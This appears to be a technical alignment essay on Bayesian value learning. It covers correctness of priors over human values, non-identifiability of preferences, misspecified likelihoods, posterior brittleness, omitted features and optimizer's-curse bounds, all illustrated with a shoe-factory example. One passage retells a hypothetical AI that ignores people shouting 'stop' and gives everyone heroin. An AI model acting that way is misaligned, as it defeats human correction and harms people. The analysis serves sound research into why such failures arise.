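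Suppose an irreversible action is worth +100 or −80 with equal probability, and doing nothing is worth 0. Acting now has an expected utility of 10. If the agent waits, it will learn which case it is in, but the delay reduces the value of acting by 5%. It then acts only in the good case, so waiting has an expected utility of 0.5 × 95 = 47.5. The agent should wait, although acting now is better than never acting.

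If the agent doesn't expect to learn anything, waiting only reduces the mean from 10 to 9.5, so it acts at once and accepts an even chance of −80. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) separates the value of being able to act later from the value of learning before acting. Here the first is 9.5 and the second is 38, so the agent should act now only if the mean utility of acting now exceeds their sum, 47.5.

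Waiting can be worthwhile even if the agent is unlikely to learn the truth. If delay causes a 5% loss, a 1.4% chance of learning the truth is enough to justify waiting. Imperfect evidence can also be enough if it points the right way at least 57% of the time.

But the agent calculates the value of waiting from its own probabilities. If it were more than about 94% sure that the action was good, it would act immediately, because the 5% loss from delay would outweigh the harm it expected to avoid. Suppose it is 95% sure when the right probability is 50%. It then acts immediately, which is worth 10, instead of waiting, which is worth 47.5. Half the time, it causes an irreversible loss that waiting would have prevented.

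## What would make a prior over human values correct?

In the example of the irreversible action, 50% was the right probability because the example said so. Nobody can stipulate the right probability for a hypothesis about what people value, and it isn't obvious what would make one right. In the debate about averaging over values, a "correct" prior can mean at least five things:

- Sampling: the true values came out of a random process with the prior's probabilities, like a ball out of an urn.
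- Credence: the prior states how confident some actual person is in each hypothesis.
- Knowledge: the prior contains everything the designers know about human values and about how proxies for them fail.
- Calibration: the agent's estimates match what happens on average.
- Realizability: the prior gives the truth some weight, however small.

### What the proof needs

The optimality proof equates an action's average true utility, for given evidence, with the agent's mean utility. This holds only if the agent uses the same distribution that we use to judge it. If we judge the agent by what happens over many cases, the true values must occur as often as the prior implies, as they do in the urn.

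For some jobs, it makes sense to ask that a prior match real frequencies. An assistant with a million users, for example, could have a prior that matches the share of them who like short answers. But there is only one humanity, so a prior over its values has no such frequency to match. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski considers this kind of correctness unrealistic because the agent is a small part of the world it reasons about, so the world is far more complicated than any distribution the agent could explicitly use.

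The proof also works if we judge the agent by a person's credences and the agent shares them, but it then shows only that this person will approve of the agent's choices in advance. Someone who checks the results later may still be disappointed. Demski accepts this version of the argument, but doubts that a prior in a working system would match anyone's precise beliefs, or that people have beliefs that precise. Similarly, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that most statisticians don't believe any of the models they fit is exactly true, so their honest prior probability for the whole set is zero.

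The knowledge reading comes from the *AISC team report*, where the AI Safety Camp team's best guess is that the prior must capture all of the designers' "meta-knowledge", including where in the space of actions the proxy might stop tracking true value. A rule like "don't kill people" is an extreme example of such knowledge. The agent with symmetric errors in *All I know is Goodhart* lacked it.

The team says it is confused about what exactly such a prior would have to satisfy. One difficulty is that designers' knowledge is seldom numerical. They may know that extreme plans tend to go badly without knowing whether 60% or 95% of them do. Two priors that are both consistent with this knowledge can lead to different actions.

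### Calibration

In an example from Demski, options with estimates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower those estimates to match, and its new top choices might have estimates of about 0.989.

Calibration prevents predictable disappointment, but a calibrated agent's choices may not be the best available. A factory official who ignores all sales and always makes the mixture expects 7 and gets 7, whereas one who uses the sales correctly averages 8.2.

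Calibration also depends on experience, so it gives the least protection against extreme options that the agent has rarely or never tried. It also requires someone to observe how good each outcome really was. A factory can ask its customers a year later, but for human values in general, the observations would have to be people's own ratings, which are another proxy.

### Realizability

Realizability is a weak requirement on the prior, but it has a strong consequence if the likelihood is right. Gelman and Shalizi cite a classical result by the mathematician Joseph Doob that, roughly, the posterior will concentrate on the truth if the prior doesn't exclude it and the evidence is rich enough to identify it. In their words, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

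Suppose customers want quality, but the official starts with odds of a million to one against it. Each sale multiplies the odds on quality by 4 four times in five, and divides them by 4 otherwise. After about 17 sales the odds are even, and after another four they are 20 to 1 in favour of quality.

Demski considers realizability too weak for an agent that has to act before evidence has shifted most of the weight to the true hypothesis. As the ten-hypothesis example showed, a true hypothesis with less than half the weight may have no influence on the choice. A commenter proposed an even weaker condition, under which the true values needn't be among the hypotheses as long as some hypothesis rules out everything the true values would rule out. But a single hypothesis can't veto an action when the agent maximizes mean utility, so the condition helps only if the agent stops and asks people whenever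 one hypothesis rates an action as very bad.

### The likelihood is as hard as the prior

The official recovered from a terrible prior because the likelihood was correct. For human values, the likelihood has to describe how people act on what they want, including all the ways they fail to get it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this can't be learned from behaviour alone.

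Their agent already knows what a person would do in every situation. This complete list is called the person's policy, π. The agent tries to split the policy into a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns values into actions and contains all of the person's biases. A pair fits if applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, that is, if p(R) = π.

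Every possible reward function belongs to some pair that fits. Whatever R is, we can choose a planner that ignores it and always outputs π. The likelihood of the policy under R is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. It is undefined until someone provides P(p), a prior over planners.

The shoe factory shows why this second prior matters. Suppose customers are either all straightforward, choosing what they want 80% of the time, or all contrary, choosing the opposite 80% of the time. If they take the sturdy pair in 80% of sales, they are either straightforward people who want quality or contrary people who want quantity. An official who starts with even odds on quality and is 90% sure that customers are straightforward will never become more than 90% sure that they want quality, however many sales the official sees. An official who thinks customers are equally likely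 to be straightforward or contrary will learn nothing from the sales about what they want.

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then built three absurd pairs directly from the policy:

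- The person values nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each absurd pair takes only slightly more code than π. No pair that fits can be much simpler than π, because it takes little extra code to apply the planner to the reward function and output π. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

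A pair that people would find reasonable must also specify how strong each bias is and how that strength varies. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair must also include a standard for what counts as irrational, which cultures and individuals disagree about. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that a reasonable pair needs much more information than the policy contains.

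Ruling out the three absurd pairs wouldn't be enough. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function the way p would treat the negative of that function. Applying −p to −R then gives the same policy as applying p to R. So if a reasonable pair fits a person's behavior, so does a pair in which the person wants the exact opposite and reliably fails to get it. The two pairs are about equally complex, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their reverse.

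An agent can't reliably avoid large losses here by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that, whatever the agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

Complexity depends on the programming language, and a language could represent the reasonable pair by a single "0", but its designer would already have had to know which pair that was. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers must add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about values and rationality that can't be learned from observing behaviour. They don't regard this as hopeless, because people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, and so must already share such assumptions.

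Wrong assumptions can make the agent certain of a falsehood, even if the true values had a high prior probability. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) gives an example that transfers to the factory. Customers want quality and take the sturdy pair in two sales out of three. The official believes that customers who want quality would do so only one time in ten, and that customers who want quantity would do so nine times in ten. After 20 sturdy sales and 10 flimsy ones, the odds on quality have fallen by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If the official had expected customers who want quality to take the sturdy pair nine times in ten, which is also wrong, the sales would have led the official to the truth.

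Bervoets and colleagues also study a learner that moves only part of the way towards the Bayesian posterior, in smaller and smaller steps. Its probability on the truth ends up at 7/24 in the first case, where Bayes' rule gives zero, and at 17/24 in the second, where Bayes' rule gives a probability approaching one.

### When no hypothesis is true

It may also be that none of the agent's hypotheses describes how the evidence arises. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what Bayesian updating does then. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. Over many observations, the hypothesis whose predictions have the higher average log probability wins, and its lead grows exponentially. Gelman and Shalizi write this as

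P(h | n observations) ≈ P(h) exp(−n(d(h) − d*))

Here d(h) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of hypothesis h from the truth, the average amount by which the log probability h gives an observation falls short of the true log probability, and d* is the smallest divergence in the set. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to infinite-dimensional models, so if a set of hypotheses leaves out the truth, its size alone gives no protection.

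The hypothesis that predicts best may be a bad guide to action. Suppose customers always pick the brighter of two harmless pairs of shoes and always refuse shoes with poisonous dye. The agent has two hypotheses, both wrong:

| What customers do | Probability if they care only about brightness | Probability if they care mainly about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the brighter harmless pair | 0.7 | 0.6 |
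| Refuse the bright, poisonous pair | 0.1 | 0.99 |

If 99 choices in 100 are between harmless pairs, then after 100 choices the evidence favours the brightness hypothesis by more than 400,000 to 1. An agent that acts on that hypothesis will make poisonous shoes. The safety hypothesis predicts choices less well, but acting on it would have led only to slightly dull shoes. Poisonous shoes matter most to the customers, but they are so rare in the data that they hardly affect which hypothesis the evidence favours.

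*Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) adds that when the data contain errors or outliers, the closest hypothesis may not be meaningful or desirable, because this measure of closeness is very sensitive to them. In the shoe example, each ordinary choice favours the brightness hypothesis by a factor of 7/6. A single wrongly recorded choice would cancel the evidence from about 90 ordinary ones if it were a million times less likely under the brightness hypothesis than under its rival.

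Berk also showed that the posterior may never settle. Suppose customers pick a pair by its colour, so that half of them take the sturdy pair regardless of what they want. The official's hypotheses predict 80% and 20%, which are equally far from the truth, so each sale multiplies or divides the odds by 4 at random. After 100 sales, there is a 76% chance that the official is more than 99% sure of one hypothesis. But the odds will keep returning to even, and the official will keep switching from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a worse case, found by Peter Grünwald and John Langford, in which the posterior of an infinite-dimensional model puts most of its weight on a bad hypothesis forever, although which one keeps changing.

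This official is also badly calibrated, usually forecasting a rate close to 80% or 20% when the actual rate is always 50%. The error is clear from the sales record, but updating can't correct it because neither hypothesis allows a rate of 50%.

If the agent's actions affect what it observes, they can also change which hypothesis is closest. A factory that makes only sturdy shoes gets no data on how people react to tiny ones. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), the agent's beliefs then follow whichever hypotheses are closest given the mix of actions taken so far, and need not converge.

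One might add a "none of the above" hypothesis to the prior. Gelman and Shalizi warn that it is unclear what probability such a hypothesis gives to the evidence, and that including it would change the posterior substantially. An agent that averages utilities faces a further problem, because the hypothesis doesn't specify how good any action is.

Gelman and Shalizi prefer to treat the prior and likelihood as one model and test it by comparing data simulated from the fitted model with the real data. This test would expose the official who expects 80%, but it can't distinguish a person's values from their reverse, because the two pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann's construction predict exactly the same behaviour.

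### The estimate, the target and the values

The prior and likelihood thus determine what the agent will end up believing, whether or not people would want it to believe that. Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital distinguishes three things that people tend to conflate when they talk about "learning human values". V is what people really value. T is the formal target, which the designers gave the agent as a definition of value, hoping it means V. U is the agent's current estimate of T.

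In an example from Yudkowsky in *Moral uncertainty*, an agent's target sets the value of cake at €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot Kennedy and €10 if he didn't. The agent has a reason to study history, and it may work out which figure is correct. But the figure is correct only relative to the target, and the agent can't learn whether people like cake by studying the assassination.

Learning brings U closer to T but does not narrow the gap between T and V. It can even remove a safeguard. Designers may hope that an agent that is unsure about T will be careful in the situations where T and V differ. Yudkowsky imagines a target defined in terms of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats what people do and say as evidence about the target, so it listens when they warn it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in full detail and finds that giving everyone heroin best meets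 the target as defined. People shout "stop", but the AI already knows everything about brains that the definition refers to, so it no longer treats the shouting as evidence.

The official who misread sturdy sales went through the same process. Before any sales, the official made the mixture, which is worth 7 whatever customers want. After thirty sales, the official was sure customers wanted quantity and made tiny shoes, which were worth nothing to them.

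Yudkowsky doubts that we can solve this by making the agent permanently uncertain. If no evidence can reduce its uncertainty, it won't learn anything from being told to stop either. An agent with very broad uncertainty and a strong aversion to risk might never act. Its programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that look safe, and a powerful search would find cases that look safe but aren't.

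### Values defined by a construction

In a comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong agrees that realizability is necessary, but proposes defining a person's utility function as the output of a process that builds it from observations of that person. Normative assumptions specify how each observation changes the result. The output is then correct by definition, and it is certain to be among the hypotheses if they include everything the process could produce. Armstrong adds that the process needn't account for every future problem in advance, as long as its output would identify problems when they arise.

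This secures realizability only for T. If the assumptions are bad, the agent will learn exactly what they imply, and people may hate the result. Designers then have to ask whether people would accept what the process builds, instead of whether the prior contains people's values. That may be progress, since a process is easier to inspect and argue about than a list of probabilities.

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) concedes that the construction may not cover everything, because people may be uncertain about values in ways that the AI's model can't include. Demski quotes this passage and would prefer methods that don't assume realizability, partly because "humans don't really have a utility function, not exactly", but admits to not having fully absorbed Armstrong's point.

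### If there is no single utility function

One kind of non-uniqueness in utility functions is harmless. Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that decision theorists normally treat a utility function as unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies all its values by a positive number and adds a constant. This leaves the ranking of all actions and lotteries unchanged. An agent that averages several hypotheses about values still needs a common scale for them, but each hypothesis still gives a definite ranking.

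People may not have stable values for a prior to be correct about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes the assumption that a utility function can represent human preferences, and rejects treating preferences as the basis of alignment. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions. They also cite a study in which some participants changed their minds about which choice in Allais's lotteries was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

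If no utility function is the true one, credences about which one is true aren't about anything. Demski says it then becomes unclear how even to ask how well the agent does. An agent could still be calibrated about something observable, such as whether people will approve of an outcome after thinking it over. It could also keep maximizing a weighted average of utility functions, but the weights would express a compromise between different descriptions of what people want. We could call such weights fair or unfair, but the optimality proof would no longer apply to them.

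If every defensible description of human values ranks an action below doing nothing, then an agent that considers only those descriptions will never prefer that action to doing nothing, however it weights them or scales their utilities. Where the descriptions disagree, for instance over how much freedom to give up for safety, the agent's choice depends on the weights, and no fact about people's values makes one set of weights correct.

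## How much harm does a slightly wrong prior do?

Even if a correct prior over human values exists, designers are unlikely to write it down exactly, so a real agent will maximize an estimate of the correct mean utility. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski asks why this should go better than maximizing any other proxy, since an average of imperfect utility functions is also imperfect. The average may be closer to the truth than the individual functions and so withstand more optimization. Demski calls this "a quantitative distinction, not a qualitative one" and suspects that the average would still fail about as badly under enough optimization.

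The *AISC team report*, from AI Safety Camp, calls the same problem a "second-level Goodhart's law". An agent without ideal beliefs has to correct the proxy scores using estimated beliefs, so it again maximizes a stand-in for the right objective. In one simulation, the scores of "safe" actions tracked their true values, while the scores of "unsafe" actions were nearly useless. An agent with ideal beliefs could tell the two apart and avoid the unsafe actions, but with estimated beliefs, the unsafe actions still produced a Goodhart effect.

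The agent could try to allow for errors in its beliefs by spreading probability over several possible posteriors. The team doubts that this would help, because the first estimate should already contain everything the agent knows. Calculating expected utility also averages the posteriors into one, so an official who thinks the right probability of "quality" is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5 will act exactly like one who puts it at 0.7.

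### When the error is small for every action

Let M(a) be the agent's estimate of the mean utility of action a, and Û(a) the correct mean utility. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every action. The agent then loses at most 2ε, for the same reason as when every hypothesis is close to the true utility function. If a* is the action with the highest correct mean utility and b is the one the agent picks, so that M(b) ≥ M(a*), then

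Û(b) ≥ M(b) − ε ≥ M(a*) − ε ≥ Û(a*) − 2ε

The limit on the harm is the same whether the agent searches ten actions or a trillion. Extra optimization can't push the harm past that limit, so Demski's suspicion is wrong for errors of this kind.

We can derive such a limit from the probabilities. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of hypotheses. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

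δ = ½ Σ |Q(u) − P(u)|

Here P is the correct posterior and Q is the agent's. If P gives "quality" a probability of 0.6 and Q gives it 0.8, the distance δ is 0.2. A distance of 0 means the posteriors are identical, and 1 means they have no hypothesis in common.

The error in an action's mean utility is Σ (Q(u) − P(u)) u(a). The positive differences add up to δ and the negative ones to −δ, so if all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −δ and δ. So ε is at most δ, and the agent loses at most 2δ however hard it optimizes.

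The loss can be as large as 2δ. Suppose one action is worth 1 under the first of two hypotheses and 0 under the second, and another action is worth the reverse. The correct probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but the agent assigns 0.5 to each, so δ is 0.1. The agent is then indifferent between the actions, and if it picks the second, its expected utility is 0.4 instead of 0.6, a loss of 0.2.

The loss is usually smaller than the bound. After one sturdy sale, the factory official gives "quality" a probability of 0.8 and makes sturdy shoes. If the right probability is 0.6, sturdy shoes are worth 6.8 on average and the mixture 7, so the official loses 0.2. The probability is off by 0.2 and the utilities run from 0 to 10, so the bound is 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 4. A small change in the probabilities can switch the agent to a very different action, but only if the two actions' mean utilities were already close.

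Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a similar result for Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and takes the action that is best under it. Over H rounds, a prior that is off by δ lowers the expected total reward by at most 2H²δ times the range of the rewards. For a single round this is again 2δ times the range, regardless of the number of actions. For ten rounds with rewards between 0 and 1 and a δ of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. The paper also shows that, in the worst case, this bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor.

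These limits on expected loss are fractions of the difference in utility between the worst and best outcomes. If a catastrophe has utility 0 and the best possible future has utility 1, a δ of 0.001 can lower expected utility by as much as replacing a 0.2% chance of the best future with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe.

### One bad action in a million

The first bound requires the error to be small for every action, not just on average. Suppose an agent has a million actions and estimates the value of all but one correctly. The best of the correctly estimated actions is worth 1. The agent estimates the remaining action at 2, but it is really worth −100. The average error is 102 divided by a million, or about 0.0001, but the agent takes the bad action and ends up 101 worse off than if it had taken the action worth 1.

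Tests on randomly chosen actions would probably miss the problem. An engineer who checked the agent's estimates for 1,000 random actions would have a 99.9% chance of finding no error.

A weaker optimizer would probably miss the bad action too. Suppose the agent draws N actions at random and takes the one with the highest estimate. It picks the bad action whenever the sample includes it, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^N. The last column assumes the best other action in the sample is always worth 1.

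| Actions drawn | Chance of picking the bad action | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 0 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | −8.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −63 |

This is what Demski had in mind, since estimates that do almost no harm under weak optimization are disastrous under strong optimization. Quantilizers choose at random among highly rated actions instead of taking the top one, in an attempt to stay near the upper rows of the table.

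### Errors that the hypotheses share

An agent can make such a mistake only if all its hypotheses share the same flaw. By the second bound, the error in an action's mean utility can't exceed δ times the range of the utilities. In this example the utilities run from −100 to 2 and the error is 102, which is the whole range, so δ must be 1. This means the bad action has utility 2 under every hypothesis the agent takes seriously, but −100 under every hypothesis it should take seriously.

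If utilities are unbounded, a much smaller error can do the same harm. An agent whose posterior is off by only 0.001 can misjudge an action's expected utility by 102 if the hypotheses disagree about that action's utility by 102,000. Errors in computing the mean utilities can also cause such misjudgments, even if the probabilities are right.

Flaws that differ between hypotheses do much less damage. Suppose that nine of ten equally probable hypotheses assign the bad action a utility of 2, while the tenth correctly assigns it −100. Its expected utility is −8.2, so the agent avoids it. The agent would prefer it to an action worth 1 only if the nine mistaken utilities averaged more than 12.2.

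As long as the mistaken ratings stay near 2, averaging protects the agent until its search finds an action that every hypothesis overrates. Suppose each hypothesis overrates one action in a thousand, independently of the others. Among a million actions, a single hypothesis overrates about 1,000. Two hypotheses overrate about one action in common, and three will probably have none in common. Demski is right that the gain is quantitative, but it can be very large. With ten hypotheses, the agent would have to search about 10³⁰ actions before it could expect to find one that they all overrate.

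The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the hypotheses' errors are independent. Designers fit all the hypotheses to the same evidence about people, so the hypotheses are likely to share errors. Using ten hypotheses is no better than using one if all ten assign too much value to the same thousand actions.

### From a wrong prior to a wrong posterior

So far δ has been the distance between posteriors. A designer chooses the prior, and evidence can magnify an error in it. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved that

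distance between posteriors ≤ (2/Z) × distance between priors

if both agents use the same likelihood. Z is the average likelihood of the evidence under one of the priors, on a scale where the likelihood is never above 1. Z shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the bound gets weaker. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, added lower bounds, which show that posteriors will in general become more sensitive to errors in the prior as Z falls.

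Suppose the correct prior gives "quality" a probability of 1%, and the official gives it zero. The priors differ by only 0.01. If customers do want quality, then after 20 sales, 16 of them sturdy, the correct posterior probability of "quality" is close to 1, while the official's is still 0. Sprungk points out that this doesn't contradict the theorems showing that evidence overwhelms the prior, because those theorems apply only if the prior doesn't exclude the truth.

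On average, though, the official's mistake still does little harm. We can treat each decision rule as a single action whose utility under a given hypothesis is its average over the evidence that might turn up if that hypothesis were true. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes mean utility follows the decision rule that scores best under its own prior. The 2δ bound therefore applies to the whole decision rule, with δ now the distance between the priors. More evidence doesn't weaken this bound. The official goes badly wrong only in the 1% of factories where customers want quality. But human values are a single case, so a small average loss may be little comfort.

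A wrong likelihood is more dangerous than a wrong prior because its errors add up. Suppose that, under each hypothesis, the agent's probabilities for a single observation are off by η in total variation. Over n independent observations, the error can grow to nη, and the bound on the loss becomes 2(δ + nη). If η is 0.01, the bound is uninformative after 50 observations because it covers the entire range of utilities.

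A small error in the likelihood can determine what the agent ends up believing if the hypotheses predict nearly the same behaviour. Suppose the official expects customers who want quality to take the sturdy pair 52% of the time, and customers who want quantity to take it 50% of the time. Customers actually want quality but take the sturdy pair 50.5% of the time. The official's prediction for customers who want quality is off by only 1.5 percentage points, but the prediction for customers who want quantity is closer, at 0.5 points from the actual rate. Starting from even odds, the official will typically reach 20 to 1 in favour of quantity after about 7,500 sales.

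In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) show that small biases in human behaviour, if deliberately chosen to do harm, can make the inferred reward function arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human. They checked this on control tasks with simulated and human data.

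The harm depends on the kind of error as well as its size. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had. For example, if sturdy shoes have sold out, a customer who wants them may settle for flimsy ones, and an official who doesn't know about the shortage will count the sale as evidence that the customer values quantity. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst one for their true goal among the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite goal. Other mistakes about the options do less harm, so designers may be able to err on the safer side.

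### Bayesian brittleness

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) studies how far a small change to the prior and the model can move a posterior. It begins with a case where small errors are harmless. A bag contains 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses ten heads in a row, so the probability that it is the always-heads coin is about 0.91. If the "fair" coins really land heads 49% of the time, the correct probability is 0.93. An observer who thinks they are perfectly fair, and that the bag holds 100 coins, still calculates 0.91.

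The problem arises with precise measurements on a continuous scale. In the main example, a statistician wants to know the mean of an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 and has a single measurement, 0.5. Each candidate distribution has a parameter θ between 0 and 1, with most of its probability near 0 when θ is near 0 and near 1 when θ is near 1. If every θ is equally likely beforehand, the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5.

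Suppose we now cut a narrow gap around 0.5 in every candidate with θ below 0.999, making values in the gap a billion times less likely. Because the gap is narrow, each candidate hardly changes in total variation. But the measurement lies inside the gap, so nearly all the posterior probability moves to candidates with θ above 0.999, and the estimate of the mean jumps from 0.5 to nearly 1. If we had instead cut the gap in every candidate with θ above 0.001, the estimate would have fallen to nearly 0.

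Owhadi and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions and with sufficiently precise measurements, an arbitrarily small change to the prior can move the posterior estimate anywhere in the range possible under the original prior. They call this brittleness and showed that it is common. More data points don't prevent it.

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) responds to the objection that nobody would choose such a strange prior, because someone has to design it after seeing the data. The paper argues that the worst prior in any sensitivity analysis depends on the data, so the objection would rule out sensitivity analysis altogether.

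Requiring all the candidates to give the data similar probabilities would exclude the gaps, but it would also limit what anyone can learn. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity whose highest possible estimate is 0.5 before any data arrive. They require each candidate's probability for the data to be within a factor α of a reference value. If α is 1, the data can't be used to distinguish between candidates, so the limit stays at 0.5. The limit rises to 0.8 if α is 2, and to 0.99 if α is 10. When the tolerance applies to each data point separately, it compounds, so a tolerance of 10% per data point raises the limit to 0.99 after 25 data points.

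This doesn't contradict Sprungk's theorem, because the two results measure closeness differently. Sprungk holds the observed data fixed and counts two likelihoods as close only if they are similar for those data. In the example with the gap, the two likelihoods differ by a factor of a billion at the value the statistician measured.

Brittleness also doesn't contradict the 2δ bound on average loss, because it is a worst-case result. A measurement will seldom fall in a very narrow gap, so an agent that wrongly believed in the gap would lose little on average. Owhadi and colleagues say that worst-case bounds aren't the only measure of robustness. Brittleness matters more for an agent that learns from rich data. A customer's choice between two pairs of shoes is like a coin toss, with only a few possible results. A video of the customer is more like the precise measurement, because any particular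 recording is extremely improbable under every hypothesis, so small differences between the models can change the odds a great deal.

### Features that no hypothesis mentions

The flaw that all the hypotheses are most likely to share is an omission. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several features that people value. For a recommendation system, these could include advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. More of each is better, but resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible level. A robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of the features.

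Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lowest level there. If one were not, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it further and using the freed resources to raise a feature the proxy includes.

Optimizing an incomplete proxy can be disastrous, and the second theorem gives a condition under which it is. Suppose that pushing the world far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any given level of welfare. Then, if the features the proxy leaves out can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy will eventually push people's welfare below any given level. The condition is also necessary for this to hold for every incomplete proxy.

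Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In Neth's example, people care about happiness x and beauty y, true utility is x + y, and neither x nor y can fall below zero. Limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20. A robot that maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. If the world started with 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, utility rises from 4 to 4.25. The condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether people end up worse off than they started. It also excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can plainly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

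Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every best possible state, at least one neglected feature is above its lowest level. The proxy then never leads to the best state.
- Actual Balance: some neglected feature is above its lowest level now, and every possible state with that feature at its lowest level is worse than the present one. The proxy then eventually makes things worse than the status quo.

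The best possible state in the example has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64, so Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts. Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 of each but not if it starts with 2. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible for the real world, which is at least somewhat well-rounded. These results concern where optimization ends up and don't show how soon things go wrong.

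An average over value hypotheses is a proxy that depends on every feature that appears in at least one hypothesis with positive probability. If beauty appears in none of them, it doesn't appear in the average either, and the first theorem applies in full. A thousand hypotheses about different kinds of happiness would still leave beauty at zero. Updating won't help, because evidence only moves probability between hypotheses the agent already has. Neth similarly argues that a set of proxies can still miss what nobody can measure.

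If one hypothesis does include beauty, the outcome depends on that hypothesis's probability. Suppose the agent gives probability w to the true utility function, x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the rest to happiness alone. It then maximizes x + wy.

| Probability of the true hypothesis | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| 5% | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
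| 10% | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 50% | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 100% | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |

If the agent assigns the true hypothesis a probability below about 5.3%, that hypothesis has no effect on what the agent does. If the world started with 3 of each, the agent leaves people better off than they were only if that probability is above 25%.

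## Can strong optimization exploit errors in approximate inference?

An agent with the right prior and likelihood can still get its mean utilities wrong, because it usually can't compute them exactly. If a hypothesis about values consists of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, hypotheses to average over. A real system therefore approximates the posterior and looks for the action with the highest approximate value. The amount of harm this causes depends on the method of approximation.

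### Averaging over a finite sample

The simplest method draws M hypotheses at random from the posterior and averages each action's utility over them. Each average is unbiased, but the agent picks the action with the highest one, so the optimizer's curse applies.

Suppose each action's utility has a standard deviation of σ across the posterior. An average over M independent draws then has an error with standard deviation s = σ/√M. Let ε₁ to ε_K be the errors for K actions, and assume they are roughly normal. The chosen action's error can't exceed the largest of them. For any positive number λ,

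exp(λ E[max ε]) ≤ E[exp(λ max ε)] ≤ Σ E[exp(λ εₖ)] = K exp(λ²s²/2)

The first step is Jensen's inequality, which applies because the exponential function curves upwards. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is no greater than their sum, and the last is a standard formula for normal distributions. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

E[max ε] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λs²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K)/s, so

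E[max ε] ≤ s√(2 ln K) = σ√(2 ln K / M)

| Actions searched | Greatest average overstatement with 100 draws | Draws that keep it below 0.1σ |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 0.37σ | 1,382 |
| A million | 0.53σ | 2,764 |
| A trillion | 0.74σ | 5,527 |

The same expression bounds the expected utility the agent loses by using a sample. The chosen action's estimate is at least as high as the best action's, so the loss is at most the chosen action's error minus the best action's error. The best action's error averages zero, so the expected loss is at most the chosen action's expected error.

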